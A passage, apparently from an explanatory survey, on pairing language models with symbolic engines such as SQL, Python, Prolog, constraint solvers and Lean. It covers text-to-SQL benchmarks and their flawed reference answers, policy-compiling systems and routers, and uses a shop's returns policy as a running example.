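    WHEN note IS NOT NULL THEN 'ask a clerk'
    WHEN item = 'Gift card' THEN 'refuse'
    WHEN julianday('2026-06-01') - julianday(delivered) <= 30
      THEN 'accept'
    ELSE 'refuse'
  END AS decision
FROM orders;
```

For each order, the engine checks the conditions from top to bottom and stops at the first one that holds. The function "julianday" converts a date to a running count of days. The program accepts the laptop (A, 22 days) and the lamp (D, 30 days) and refuses the first gift card (B). It leaves the kettle (C) and the second gift card (E) to a clerk, though it could also pass their notes to a language model.

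Two details of the program settle questions that the policy leaves open. Writing "<= 30" makes 1 June the last day for the lamp. Checking for a note first means somebody reads E's complaint before the gift card rule applies. If the model had put the gift card rule first, the program would still have run without errors, but it would have refused E without anyone reading the note.

### Repairs in a large database

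The shop's schema fits in a few lines, but a company's may not fit in a prompt. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the software company DevRev, whose database has 13,898 fields, some nested four levels deep. The model first reads a catalog with one line about each table, picks the tables that look relevant, and then requests their details.

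The system sorts errors into more than 15 classes, because different errors need different repairs. If a table or column is missing, the system fetches more tables, because the model needs to see more of the schema before it can fix the query. For other errors, the system gives the model a specific instruction and a record of all earlier attempts, so that the model doesn't repeat them. Some mistakes, such as a function name from another company's version of SQL, are fixed by ordinary code without the model. The system also keeps a list of lessons for later questions, such as the need to divide the times in one database by a million.

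This system answered 91.7% of 900 test questions correctly, and the next best system answered 37.1%. The same team designed the system and the test, and all the questions concern a single company's data, so the margin would probably be smaller elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that generic error messages are not enough when the data has an unusual structure.

### Python, logic and what replaced the early methods

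Researchers developed the basic methods in 2022 and 2023, before models could decide on their own when to use an engine. In two methods from 2022, Program-Aided Language Models (PAL) and Program of Thoughts, a model answered word problems by writing Python. The model read the problem and chose the operations, and the interpreter did the arithmetic.

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, give an example of such a program written by GPT-4o, a later model. The problem asks for the total downloads of a piece of software that had 531,811 in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30% fewer in its third than in its second. GPT-4o wrote one line of Python for each statement and one for the sum, which comes to 3,244,047.1. The total is not a whole number, as a download count should be, because the test's designers had replaced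 a number in an easier problem with a large one. Nothing in the program required a whole number, so the interpreter returned the result without an error.

A Python program of this kind is imperative, meaning it lists the steps to carry out. In two methods from 2023, Logic-LM and SatLM, the model instead wrote input for solvers and similar engines. In Logic-LM, the model translated problems into logic programs, constraints or formulas of yes-or-no variables, and received error messages so it could correct its translation. In SatLM, it wrote declarative specifications, which state what must be true of the answer and leave the solver to find it.

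Declarative programs suit logic puzzles like one that He and Wang used as an example for their models. Arnold, Peter and Eric live in three houses in a row, and each has a different lunch and favorite color. Eric eats spaghetti and likes yellow, and Peter lives directly to his left. The person who likes red lives next to the person who likes yellow and also next to the person who eats pizza. The model has to write only one line for each clue, such as "the positions of red and yellow differ by 1".

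The solver then tries possibilities. If Eric lives in the middle, red must be at one end of the row, so the pizza would have to be in the middle too, but Eric is already eating spaghetti there. The solver backtracks, undoing the failed choice and trying another. Placing Eric on the right satisfies all the clues, with Arnold eating pizza on the left and Peter, who likes red, eating the remaining lunch.

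These early methods each had a fixed procedure and usually a fixed target language. Developers now train all major models to call external programs. Szeider describes the resulting change from fixed sequences of prompts to agents, in which the model decides when to run a program and how to use the result. An agent can also combine languages. *ProSPy* (2026) describes one that fetches data with SQL, finishes the calculation in Python, and revises its code after errors or invalid results.

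Connecting models to engines has also become easier. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives agents and tools a common interface. With it, ten agents and ten tools need 20 adapters instead of 100. Szeider used the protocol to give models access to several solvers. The model adds, replaces or deletes one constraint at a time, and the software checks each change before applying it. If a change is invalid, the model gets the line and column of the error, and the formal statement stays the same.

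### When does a solver help?

He and Wang compared GPT-4o's own written reasoning with programs that it wrote in Python or Prolog. For some of the tests, they also put one worked example in the prompt. It copied each sentence of a problem as a comment and followed it with a formal translation. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Own reasoning | Prolog | Prolog with example | Python | Python with example |
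|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Reversed (word problems with a missing input) | 90.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| GSM-Hard (word problems with large numbers) | 69.1 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles about houses) | 28.2 | 28.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 | 71.7 |
| EntailmentBank (conclusions from science facts) | 81.8 | 27.4 | – | – | – |

The largest gain was on the puzzles. A puzzle with six houses and six features has (6!)⁶ possible arrangements, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. That is too many to check one by one, and even a clever search may involve many wrong guesses. A model that reasons in words has to notice every dead end and undo everything that followed from the wrong guess. He and Wang found that GPT-4o tended to apply one rule after another instead of using trial and error. It also made deductions that didn't follow from the clues. A program needs only about one extra line for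 each extra clue, even if the search becomes much larger.

CodeLlama-13B, a small model specialized in Python, solved 35.2% of the puzzles with a solver, more than GPT-4o solved by reasoning alone.

Even with the solver, accuracy fell as puzzles grew. GPT-4o with Python solved every puzzle with two houses and two features, 75% of those with four of each, and 12.5% of those with six of each. Larger puzzles have more clues, and one mistranslated clue can ruin the solution. With Prolog, accuracy on four-house puzzles dropped from 70% with five features to zero with six. Such a sudden drop looks more like a search that ran out of time than a failure of translation, though He and Wang do not give the cause.

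On EntailmentBank, a system has to show how a conclusion follows from a set of facts, but the facts rarely state everything the proof needs. For example, they might say that plants reduce the carbon dioxide in the air by absorbing it, and that trees absorb carbon dioxide. Readers conclude that trees reduce the carbon dioxide in the air, hardly noticing that they have used a third fact, that trees are plants. A model that reasons in words fills such gaps as it goes, but Prolog can use only the lines in the program. If the model writing the program leaves out the third fact, or writes "absorb" in one line and "take in" in another, Prolog finds no proof even though every line is true. Lenat's rule for medical interviews failed for much the same reason.

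However, the drop from 81.8% to 27.4% probably exaggerates this weakness, because the Prolog prompt included no worked example. Prolog without an example hardly helped on the puzzles either. Adding a single example there doubled its score, partly because GPT-4o otherwise tended to write imperative programs that skipped reasoning steps. He and Wang didn't try an example on EntailmentBank, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from unstated knowledge and how much from badly written Prolog.

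The experiment also shows that error messages alone are of limited help. Whenever a program had a syntax error, He and Wang let the model try again, up to ten attempts in all. On GSM-Hard, without an example, this raised the Prolog score from 49% to 71% but the Python score only from 75% to 76%, because GPT-4o made few syntax errors in Python. On a sample of medium-sized puzzles, more attempts made almost no difference to GPT-4o's scores in either language, because the programs already ran and the remaining mistakes were in how they described the houses.

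GPT-4o was released in May 2024 and answers without the long reasoning that current models do first, so its score of 28.2% on the puzzles doesn't show what a current model can do alone. The reasons for the gains and losses should stay valid longer than the score, because a solver still searches exactly and uses only what the program states.

### An agent that tests its own constraints

Running a program on an engine can reveal more than syntax errors. Szeider (2025), in *CP-Agent*, gave a model a Python session that stays open between steps, so the model can build a set of constraints gradually, try them on small cases, and check whether the solver's answer meets the requirements. The instructions specific to constraint problems were fewer than 50 lines long, and an earlier version with about 800 lines was no better.

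One problem asks which digits the letters stand for in a sum of 20-digit numbers. The agent first treated each number as a single variable, and the program failed because the solver cannot store integers that large. The agent then redesigned the constraints to add the numbers column by column and carry a 0 or a 1, as people do on paper. Correcting the first program's syntax would not have helped, because its approach was unworkable.

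Szeider tested the agent on CP-Bench, a set of 101 constraint problems that includes timetables, routes and puzzles. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, the agent solved all 101 in each of three runs, averaging 52 seconds per problem. It ran code once for the simplest problems and about 28 times for the hardest. The best earlier result was about 70%, from a fixed procedure that sampled several answers from GPT-4-turbo and had the model check them.

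The gap between 70% and 100% does not measure the benefit of solver feedback, because the model and the test also changed. Before the final runs, Szeider clarified 31 ambiguous problem descriptions, specified the output format for every problem, and corrected 19 of the reference models, the formal statements that decide whether an answer is right. Nine of these contained logical errors, and the other ten could reject correct answers because they had extra constraints that ruled out equivalent solutions. If all 19 had rejected correct answers, a perfect system would have scored only 81% on the original test. Szeider accepts that the two results are not directly comparable, since the fixed procedure might also have done better on the corrected problems.

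Almost a third of the problem descriptions had to be clarified, although they came from collections that specialists had put together. One description asked for the shortest tour between points without saying whether to round the distances or cut off the decimals, and the two readings can have different shortest tours. Feedback from the solver cannot settle this, because the solver will solve either version. The perfect score therefore applies to problems that somebody has already made precise.

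Many of the problems are also well known, so the model may have seen solutions in training. Szeider's experiments with the golf problem give some evidence that models don't rely on recall alone. Models proposed constraints that were as good or better when the problem was reworded to be about zoo animals instead of golfers, but worse when abstract symbols replaced all the meaningful names.

The method also works with five other models, which succeeded in 80% to 97% of runs on ten of the problems. The weaker models failed mostly on a basketball schedule with nine kinds of requirement. Extra planning tools did not reliably help. A to-do list reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's successes on hard problems from 52 to 45 out of 60, though it helped with three of the problems.

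### Questions to databases

Text-to-SQL, the translation of questions into database queries, has been tested for much longer. One of its main benchmarks, BIRD, has 12,751 questions about 95 databases and counts an answer as correct if the query returns the same result as a reference query. Many questions come with a hint, such as which code in the data means "owner". The table combines the leaderboard on BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* with later results from *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) and *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

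| Date | System | Score on BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Codex | 36.5% |
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | 54.9% |
| July 2024 | Distillery with GPT-4o | 71.8% |
| September 2025 | Agentar-Scale-SQL | 81.7% |
| August 2026 | Best on the leaderboard | 82% |

Data engineers and students scored 92.96% on BIRD. The top systems combine a model with several stages that select columns, write multiple candidate queries, fix errors and choose among the remaining candidates. BIRD also ranks single models, and Google Cloud explains that this ranking limits preprocessing and agents to measure the model's own ability. Google's Gemini-SQL2 led that ranking in June 2026 with 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%.

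Scores on Spider 2.0, a benchmark with larger databases, have risen far more. Its databases often have over 1,000 columns, and a correct query can be more than 100 lines long. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page lists early results of 17.1% for o1-preview and 10.1% for GPT-4o, which had scored 86.6% on the original Spider. By February 2026, the agent QUVI, using Gemini 3 Pro, had reached 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions.

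QUVI's score depends on both the model and a curated layer of knowledge about each database. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) explains that this layer connects business terms to the actual tables and columns. The model writes a structured query in those terms, and a conventional program translates it into SQL. Systems given only the raw schema lack this knowledge.

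In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined which part of this arrangement the model needs. They removed the translator, which was also the model's only way to see the real names of tables and columns. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 76.8% of the SQLite tasks, because it could often guess that a term such as "album ID" referred to the column "AlbumId". When they replaced the real names with codes such as "c_06e4c", the success rate fell to 22.2%.

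Khoeurn and colleagues also tried replacing the translator with a simple lookup that gave the model the real name for each term and left it to write the SQL. This did better than the translator in all eight combinations of model and database they tested, significantly so in six. Having the real names therefore mattered more than having the translator's rules for writing SQL. The translator could not express every query, partly because it could join only tables that were directly linked.

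### Wrong reference answers

All these scores depend on reference queries that people wrote, and many of the queries are wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had an AI agent look for problems and human experts check its reports. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions from BIRD (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries (62.8%). Some of the mistakes would be familiar to the shop:

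- Four Spider queries cut off the last day of a period. They treat its end date as midnight at the start of that day, so they miss almost everything that happened on it.
- Several BIRD queries calculate a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which gives a result one year too high until the patient's birthday.
- Three BIRD queries take "K-12" to mean grades 1 through 12, although the K stands for kindergarten.
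- Seven Spider questions accept an answer only if the query has removed certain quotation marks, which the questions do not mention.

Estimates of the error rate vary because auditors define errors differently. Jin and Zhu also count ambiguous questions as errors. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, checked 200 random BIRD questions by hand and found errors in 34% of them. Their automatic method, which looks for cases where several models disagree with the reference, estimated 37% for the whole development set. BIRD's maintainers released a corrected version in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors found in the sample.

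Errors on this scale change the rankings. Jin and Zhu took a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 in which they found errors, and retested 16 systems on the whole sample. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the system that had been second fell to eleventh. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a gap of up to about five points between two systems on the development set may be meaningless. Gemini-SQL2 leads GPT-5.5 by more than that, but the gaps between most top systems are within those five points.

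The true accuracy of the best systems is probably higher than their BIRD scores suggest. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) found that more than two-thirds of a strong system's apparent failures came from flawed reference queries. Some wrong queries also pass because they happen to return the right rows or repeat the reference's mistake. In Jin and Zhu's test, the corrections raised the scores of twelve systems and lowered those of four.

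QUVI's 94.15% is harder to interpret. If most of the Spider 2.0-Snow references had still been wrong, a system could have scored that high only by reproducing many of their errors. Jin and Zhu examined the references as they stood in August 2025, and the maintainers updated them that October. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that many questions have several valid queries with different correct results, and that the maintainers have therefore kept changing the scoring. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from fairer marking, and some from systems adapting to the benchmark's conventions.

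Wrong reference queries also harm training, because a model may be rewarded for matching them. Zhu and colleagues audited about 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and found that 52.1% of the reference queries were incorrect. They used expert-checked examples to train a single model, ReViSQL-K2.6, which has no surrounding stages. By choosing the most common result among 16 attempts, it passed the human score of 92.96% at $0.56 per question and beat GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. But the model was tested on a corrected set of questions, while the human score comes from the original BIRD, so nobody yet knows how people would do on the corrected set.

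## What if only part of a problem fits into rules?

The SQL program sends the kettle, order C, to a clerk, because no date arithmetic can decide whether "stopped heating after a week" describes a fault. The rest of the policy needs only arithmetic and simple comparisons. A program can therefore do the exact part itself and ask a language model one question about the note:

```python
def decide(item, delivered, note, today):
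    days = (today - delivered).days
    if item != "Gift card" and days <= 30:
        return "accept"
    if note and ask_model("Does this note say the item is faulty?", note):
        return "ask a clerk" if item == "Gift card" else "accept"
    return "refuse"
```

The function "ask_model" is a neural predicate, as in DeepProbLog, but a language model answers it without training for the task. The decisions on the laptop, the lamp and the first gift card are the same as in the SQL version, and only the kettle and the second gift card (E) need the model. If the model answers yes both times, the program accepts the kettle and passes the second gift card to a clerk, because it falls under two conflicting rules.

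Sometimes a language model can make a judgment once, while a rule is being written, and the finished program can run without it. In *Tabularis Formatus*, Singh, Cambronero Sánchez and colleagues (2025) describe a system that suggests rules for highlighting spreadsheet cells. A language model can tell from the column names that budget minus cost is meaningful, but their purely symbolic search would never find that quantity. The resulting rule, such as "highlight a project if its budget exceeds its cost by more than 1,000", contains only arithmetic, so the spreadsheet can apply it without a model. This works because the columns mean the same thing in every row, whereas customers' notes all differ, so the shop needs a new judgment for each one.

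### Model calls inside a database query

*Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes Binder, an early system that wrote such mixed programs. In one example, the task is to find the best-selling shirt that is made in North America and contains no chemicals. The table lists countries but not continents, so SQL alone can't do this. Binder has Codex write a query with the call f("North America?"; Made_in) where a column would normally go. Codex then reads the list of countries and returns a new column with a yes or no for each row. In another call, Codex judges from each shirt's description whether it contains chemicals, and the database filters and sorts the rows as usual.

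The test questions were about tables from Wikipedia. An earlier project had been unable to express about a fifth of them in SQL. These are the results on the development set:

| Method | Questions without a SQL version | Questions with one | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex answers directly | 40.3% | 53.4% | 50.5% |
| Codex writes SQL | 31.2% | 68.4% | 60.2% |
| Binder | 41.3% | 71.8% | 65.0% |

Binder did about as well as direct answering on questions where SQL was weak, and slightly better than SQL on questions where SQL was strong. The second group is more than three times as large, so this small gain accounts for slightly over half of Binder's lead over SQL. Model calls apparently also helped with questions that SQL could have handled, perhaps because they work better on untidy cells.

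Binder writes a new program for each question, while Wang and colleagues learn one reusable program from labeled examples. The program is a decision tree in which each branching point is a question to a language model. Their method finds the part of the tree that makes the most mistakes, has a model summarize the examples there into a rule, and adds the rule as a new branching point. One test was to identify creatures from a video game released after the models' training data ended. A shop could learn such a tree from its clerks' past decisions, but it already has a written policy to start from.

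### Documents that are partly logical

Policies often join vague terms with exact words such as "and", "or" and "except". Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, designed a notation called Logitext for such documents. An annotator marks each vague clause, which becomes a yes-or-no question for a language model, and a formula connects the answers. In their example, a moderation policy defines a disruptive message as follows, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

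disruptive = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ (C₃ ∨ C₄ ∨ C₅)

C₁ is true if the message addresses a group, and C₂ is true if nationality, race or a similar trait defines that group. The other three stand for bias, violence and genocide. "Americans love ice cream" satisfies C₁ and C₂, so the verdict depends on whether the model classifies it as a stereotype.

Ordinary code could evaluate this formula, but Logitext uses a solver because a solver can also work in reverse, for example to help generate test messages that break the policy in every possible way. The solver assigns true or false to each clause so that the formula is satisfied, and the model writes a message to match. The model then checks the message against each clause and revises it if any answer differs from the solver's assignment. After several failed revisions, the solver tries another combination.

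Seven combinations satisfy the formula above, few enough to list by hand. Oh and colleagues tested policies with up to 21 clauses, and GPT-5 without the solver missed more than 99% of the combinations the solver found. But 21 clauses can be true or false in about two million combinations, so part of this gap reflects only how long a list a model will write.

With GPT-4o, Logitext beat a prompt with worked examples on seven of ten classification tasks from law and general language understanding. But its average accuracy was lower, 61.7% against 64.4%, because two of its three losses were large. In one of them, a question about certification in supply chains, it scored 33% and the prompt scored 72%. Programs that GPT-4o wrote for the whole task averaged 40%, so leaving the vague clauses in ordinary language was clearly better than turning everything into code.

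Oh and colleagues trace the losses to two causes. Sometimes the model misjudged a clause, although it reached the right verdict when it read the whole document at once. In other cases the annotation was wrong. The formula required every item in a list such as "x, y and z" to be true, but the items were only examples.

### Compiling a policy into a program

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) leaves the annotation to strong models, which turn a written policy into a Python program. Besides neural predicates, the program contains extractors, deterministic functions that pick out part of the input or calculate something from it, such as a message's word count. Python code selects which predicates to run on which text and combines the results. A small, cheap model evaluates the predicates without reasoning first. The program is frozen, so its owner can store and rerun it without a model rewriting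 it.

Compilation works as follows:

1. The program starts as a single predicate that contains the whole policy. The small model runs it on between 39 and 103 examples that people have labeled.
2. For each wrong verdict, a strong model works backward to find the predicate or the code that caused it. It then rewords or splits a predicate, adds an extractor, or changes the code. Every change must rest on a clause of the policy, not just on a phrase in one example.
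3. Two adversaries, also strong models, write new examples on which the program is likely to depart from the policy. One tests the whole program and the other tests one predicate at a time.
4. Another strong model, the teacher, labels each new example without seeing the label the adversary intended. If the two labels agree, the example joins the others.

The cycle repeats up to eight times, and SCOPE keeps the version that does best on the original examples.

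Under one of the policies, a support agent should connect a customer with a human after the customer has raised the same unresolved request three times. A message doesn't count if it adds information that changes the situation. An adversary wrote a dialogue in which a customer asks for a refund because a blender hasn't arrived. The customer then reports that the tracking page shows somebody signed for it, but still wants the refund, and asks again in a third message. The program counted three requests, but the teacher counted fewer, because the second message had changed the problem from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery. The predicate missed this change because it treated information as new only if it changed what the customer "fundamentally needs", which is narrower than the policy's wording.

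The table shows accuracy on four tasks. The two middle columns show results from programs that SCOPE compiled for GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model in the study. GPT-5.5 received the whole policy and reasoned at length.

| Task | GPT-5.4-nano alone | GPT-5.4-nano with program | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with program | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit an automated critic of fitness messages | 60% | 85% | 78% | 94% |
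| Check whether a support agent escalated correctly | 56% | 82% | 91% | 89% |
| Check a research agent's plan | 59% | 87% | 86% | 89% |
| Find the dashboard tiles a user means | 38% | 78% | 89% | 82% |

The last row measures the overlap between the chosen and correct tiles. The test sets have only 71 to 286 examples, so differences of a few points mean little, but the improvement for the smallest model is large on every task.

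Mazza and Levi also compared SCOPE with other automatic methods, using three models on the four tasks. SCOPE had the best score or tied for it in 10 of the 12 cases. With the strongest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, three of the four results were ties. On the fitness task, the search ended with a single predicate, which is in effect a better prompt. Splitting up a policy therefore helps less as the model that runs it improves.

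Running the programs with an inexpensive model still cost 9 to 47 times less than giving the whole policy to Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting the one-time cost of compilation. The results were also more repeatable. In five runs of the dashboard task, DeepSeek and another open model using the program changed their answer at least once on 5% to 7% of the examples, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models ran without reasoning and the other two with it, so the program may not account for the whole difference.

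The deterministic parts of such programs can be wrong too. In one intermediate version for the fitness task, the function detects a second sentence by searching for a period followed by a space and a capital letter. It would count "Ask Dr. Lee about your knee" as two sentences.

Mazza and Levi's method resembles an older form of program synthesis, in which a checker looks for inputs on which a candidate program violates its formal specification. They acknowledge that SCOPE uses a strong model to read the policy, where the older method can use a sound solver. SCOPE can therefore handle policies that no solver accepts, but it gives up formal guarantees, and the program's correctness depends on the teacher's reading. Agreement between adversary and teacher is a fairly weak safeguard, because both are Claude Opus 4.8 and may misread a clause in the same way. In the blender dialogue, a reasonable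 person could side with the program, since the customer wants a refund throughout. Even so, the adversaries seem useful, since removing them lowered accuracy by four to six points on three of the tasks, though it left accuracy unchanged on escalation.

### Sending whole questions to an engine or a model

Routing is a simpler arrangement that sends each whole question to either an engine or a model. In *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026) built a router for the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Their system runs Phi-4-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, alongside separate engines for arithmetic, algebra and simple logic.

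The router assigns each word or symbol to one of 12 types, so "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. Small state machines read this sequence and decide what kind of question it is in less than a twentieth of a millisecond. Only word problems go to the model. Sadhu and colleagues compared the router with Program of Thoughts, with Phi-4-mini writing the Python:

| Kind of question | Router | Program of Thoughts |
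|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 96% |
| Algebra | 100% | 88% |
| Logic | 100% | 16% |
| Word problems | 93% | 88% |
| All | 98.3% | 72.0% |

The logic questions account for about 21 of the 26 points between the two total scores. The router had a ready-made engine for their sentence patterns, while Phi-4-mini had to write the logical inference in Python each time. A fairer test of the routing gave Phi-4-mini the same engines and let it choose among them. It scored 58.7%, and its errors often came from failing to call the logic engine or calling the algebra engine incorrectly. The router scored 78.0% when the model could write only 30 tokens for each word problem, and 98.3% when it could write 512.

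The test had only 100 questions, 25 in each category. Even a perfect score on 25 questions is compatible with a true success rate of about 87%. The categories were also easy to tell apart, and hand-written rules sorted all 100 questions correctly too. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the perfect routing reflects how well separated the categories were. None of the categories mixes exact calculation with judgment the way order C does. Sending that whole order to an engine would leave the note unused, and sending it to a model would require the model to count the days.

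A question's subject is also a poor guide to whether code will help. *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o on 37 tasks. GPT-4o solved every Sudoku with code and none in words, but on questions about dates it scored 88% in words and 72% with code. The researchers trained a small model to steer GPT-4o towards code or words and to review its answers over up to five rounds. This raised GPT-4o's average score from 53.3 to 86.4, compared with 69.6 when it always wrote code. A score of 100 means matching the best method on every task.

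A version that made only one choice between words and code scored 77.9, so a good first choice may account for about three-quarters of the gain. The later rounds could catch a common fault, GPT-4o writing a program that contained the answer instead of computing it. The small model had trained on 28 of the tasks, but the gain was even larger on the other nine, from 34.5 to 81.3. Current models learn to call programs themselves, so a separate steering model is probably less useful today.

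### A contradiction finder that could not work

Models can still put the boundary between rules and judgment in the wrong place when they design software. In *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems*, Goedecke (2026) discusses a case that the blogger arbusto em chamas (2026) described first-hand in *I naively tried vibe-coding a memory tool for agents*. The tool was supposed to store notes for coding agents and flag any that contradicted each other. Claude, which wrote most of it, set out to translate the notes into logical atoms (short formal statements) and have a solver look for conflicts. After a few months the project had a solver and machine-checked proofs, but the tool didn't flag contradictions.

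Suppose one note reads "The server listens on port 8080" and another "We moved the API to 9000 in March". If the translation produces port(server, 8080) and port(server, 9000), the solver can find the conflict by applying a rule that a server has only one port. But if the second note becomes listens_on(api, 9000), the solver has two unrelated facts. The solver only compares symbols, so the system has to recognize during translation that the two notes are about the same thing. Claude eventually explained that the solver "never actually judges whether two memories contradict each other". Proofs about the solver could not help with this, because they take the translated facts as given.

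Goedecke would instead ask a language model whether the notes contradict each other, either in pairs or in a large batch. Comparing every pair among 1,000 notes would take 499,500 calls, so a practical version would compare only notes on similar subjects. The model would also make mistakes, but it would at least be checking for contradictions directly.

Logic can work for an agent's memory if the facts already have a fixed form. Zomer (2026), in *I accidentally turned LLM memory into program analysis*, built an engine for agents that search for security flaws. The engine works with facts such as "object_a points to object_b". If an agent finds that such a fact is wrong, the engine can also withdraw the conclusions that depended on it. The vocabulary is narrow enough that two statements of the same fact can have the same wording, which rarely happens in free-text notes.

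Goedecke suggests three reasons why a coding agent would choose such an approach:

- Most of the code that models learn from predates language models. Goedecke doubts that this is the whole story, because models don't favor outdated web libraries.
- The tasks used in reinforcement learning probably don't let a model's programs call other models, though this is a guess.
- Coding agents are simply not very good at software design. Goedecke likes this explanation most.

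The user had also asked for the "state of the art", which may have steered Claude toward research papers. The evidence is a few anecdotes, including one about Goedecke's flashcard app, where agents kept trying to sort cards by keyword instead of asking a model. These anecdotes show that the mistake happens, but not how often.

### What the exact part guarantees

If the neural answers in a mixed program are right, its verdict follows from the rules as written. The program can't miscount the days or skip the exception for gift cards. But it has no protection against a wrong answer about a note, so a wrong answer about the kettle leads to a wrong refusal.

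The program does limit where such errors can occur. Suppose 400 of the shop's 10,000 orders reach the neural predicate and the model misjudges the notes on 5% of them. Twenty orders may then get the wrong decision, and the shop knows which 400 to check.

How far an error spreads depends on the formula. In the full version of Oh and colleagues' moderation policy, a message must target a group defined by at least one of seven traits, such as nationality or gender. If a message targets a nationality, a wrong "yes" for gender changes nothing. But if it targets the fans of a football club, one wrong "yes" satisfies the condition. If each of the seven questions has a 2% chance of a wrong "yes", independently of the others, the condition is wrongly satisfied 13% of the time. The message must still meet the policy's other conditions, so not all of these errors produce a wrong verdict.

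Real errors may be less random than that. Oh and colleagues ran each test message through this policy 100 times with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model. The model usually got a given clause right every time or wrong every time, and most messages had at least one clause it always got wrong. The question about gender failed consistently across many messages, which suggests its wording was at fault. Asking it again would give the same wrong answer, so the shop would do better to compare the model's answers with notes a clerk has already judged.

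## How is a wrong translation into formal language caught?

If a language model mistranslates a shop's returns policy, the shop wrongly decides every order the mistake affects, whereas misjudging a customer's note affects only one order. The mistranslated program still runs without an error each time. An engine can check the model's work directly when the goal is already formal, such as a theorem in a proof checker's language. But the shop's policy is in ordinary English, which an engine cannot compare with a formula, so it cannot catch the mistake.

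### When the goal is already formal

The constraint that sped up the golf problem came from StreamLLM, a system that Voboril, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Szeider (2024) present in *Generating Streamlining Constraints with Large Language Models*. Researchers call such a hint to the solver a streamliner. In the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, a streamliner might require the queen in the first column to stand in the lower half. This can't rule out every solution, because flipping any solution upside down gives another, and one of the two satisfies the constraint. A streamliner without such a guarantee might exclude all solutions.

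StreamLLM finds its hints by trial and error:

1. The user supplies the formal problem and about 15 small instances that the solver can finish in seconds.
2. For about ten minutes, a language model proposes streamliners and the solver tries them on the small instances. The system discards any that cause errors or slow the solver down, and reports the results to the model. Every third round it withholds the results, to get more varied proposals.
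3. The solver runs the three best streamliners on the full problem, alongside the original version.

A bad hint wastes computing time but can't produce a wrong answer. Any solution found with the extra constraint also satisfies all the original ones, and if the hint excludes every solution, the original run still continues. On seven problems, Szeider reports that hints cut solving time by more than 90% in the best case. The savings were largest on the slowest instances and small for one problem with less structure to exploit. Some of the savings may come from constraints that an expert would have included anyway, so *Streamlined Constraint Reasoning via CNN Pattern Recognition on Enumerated Solutions* (2026) tests a later method on problems that already contain the standard improvements.

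Lean, a proof checker that is also a programming language, can check a model's proofs in a similar way. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results. In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number above 2. A mathematician who knows Lean can easily confirm that the code states this, and then doesn't have to read the proof.

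New results can be harder to match with their code. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. It later withdrew three because of a sign error, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three had Lean code. But of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise and may have published some of the code before it was finished.

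Lean checks the proof of the theorem as stated in the code. Someone still has to compare that theorem with the one in the paper, which is the same problem the shop has.

### Two formulas for one policy

The shop's policy reads: "Items may be returned within 30 days of delivery, except gift cards. Faulty items may be returned at any time." A model could translate it in either of these ways, where ¬ means "not":

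1. returnable = (within 30 days ∧ ¬gift card) ∨ faulty
2. returnable = ¬gift card ∧ (within 30 days ∨ faulty)

The exception for gift cards limits only the 30-day rule in formula 1, but it limits the whole policy in formula 2. An engine can run both formulas without an error, and they give the same decisions on orders A to D.

A solver can find where the two formulas differ by searching for facts that make one true and the other false. Here the item has to be a faulty gift card, like the one in order E, whose code doesn't work. Formula 1 accepts this order and formula 2 refuses it. The solver can't determine which result the shop wants, but the shop's owner can decide, without reading either formula, whether this customer should get a refund.

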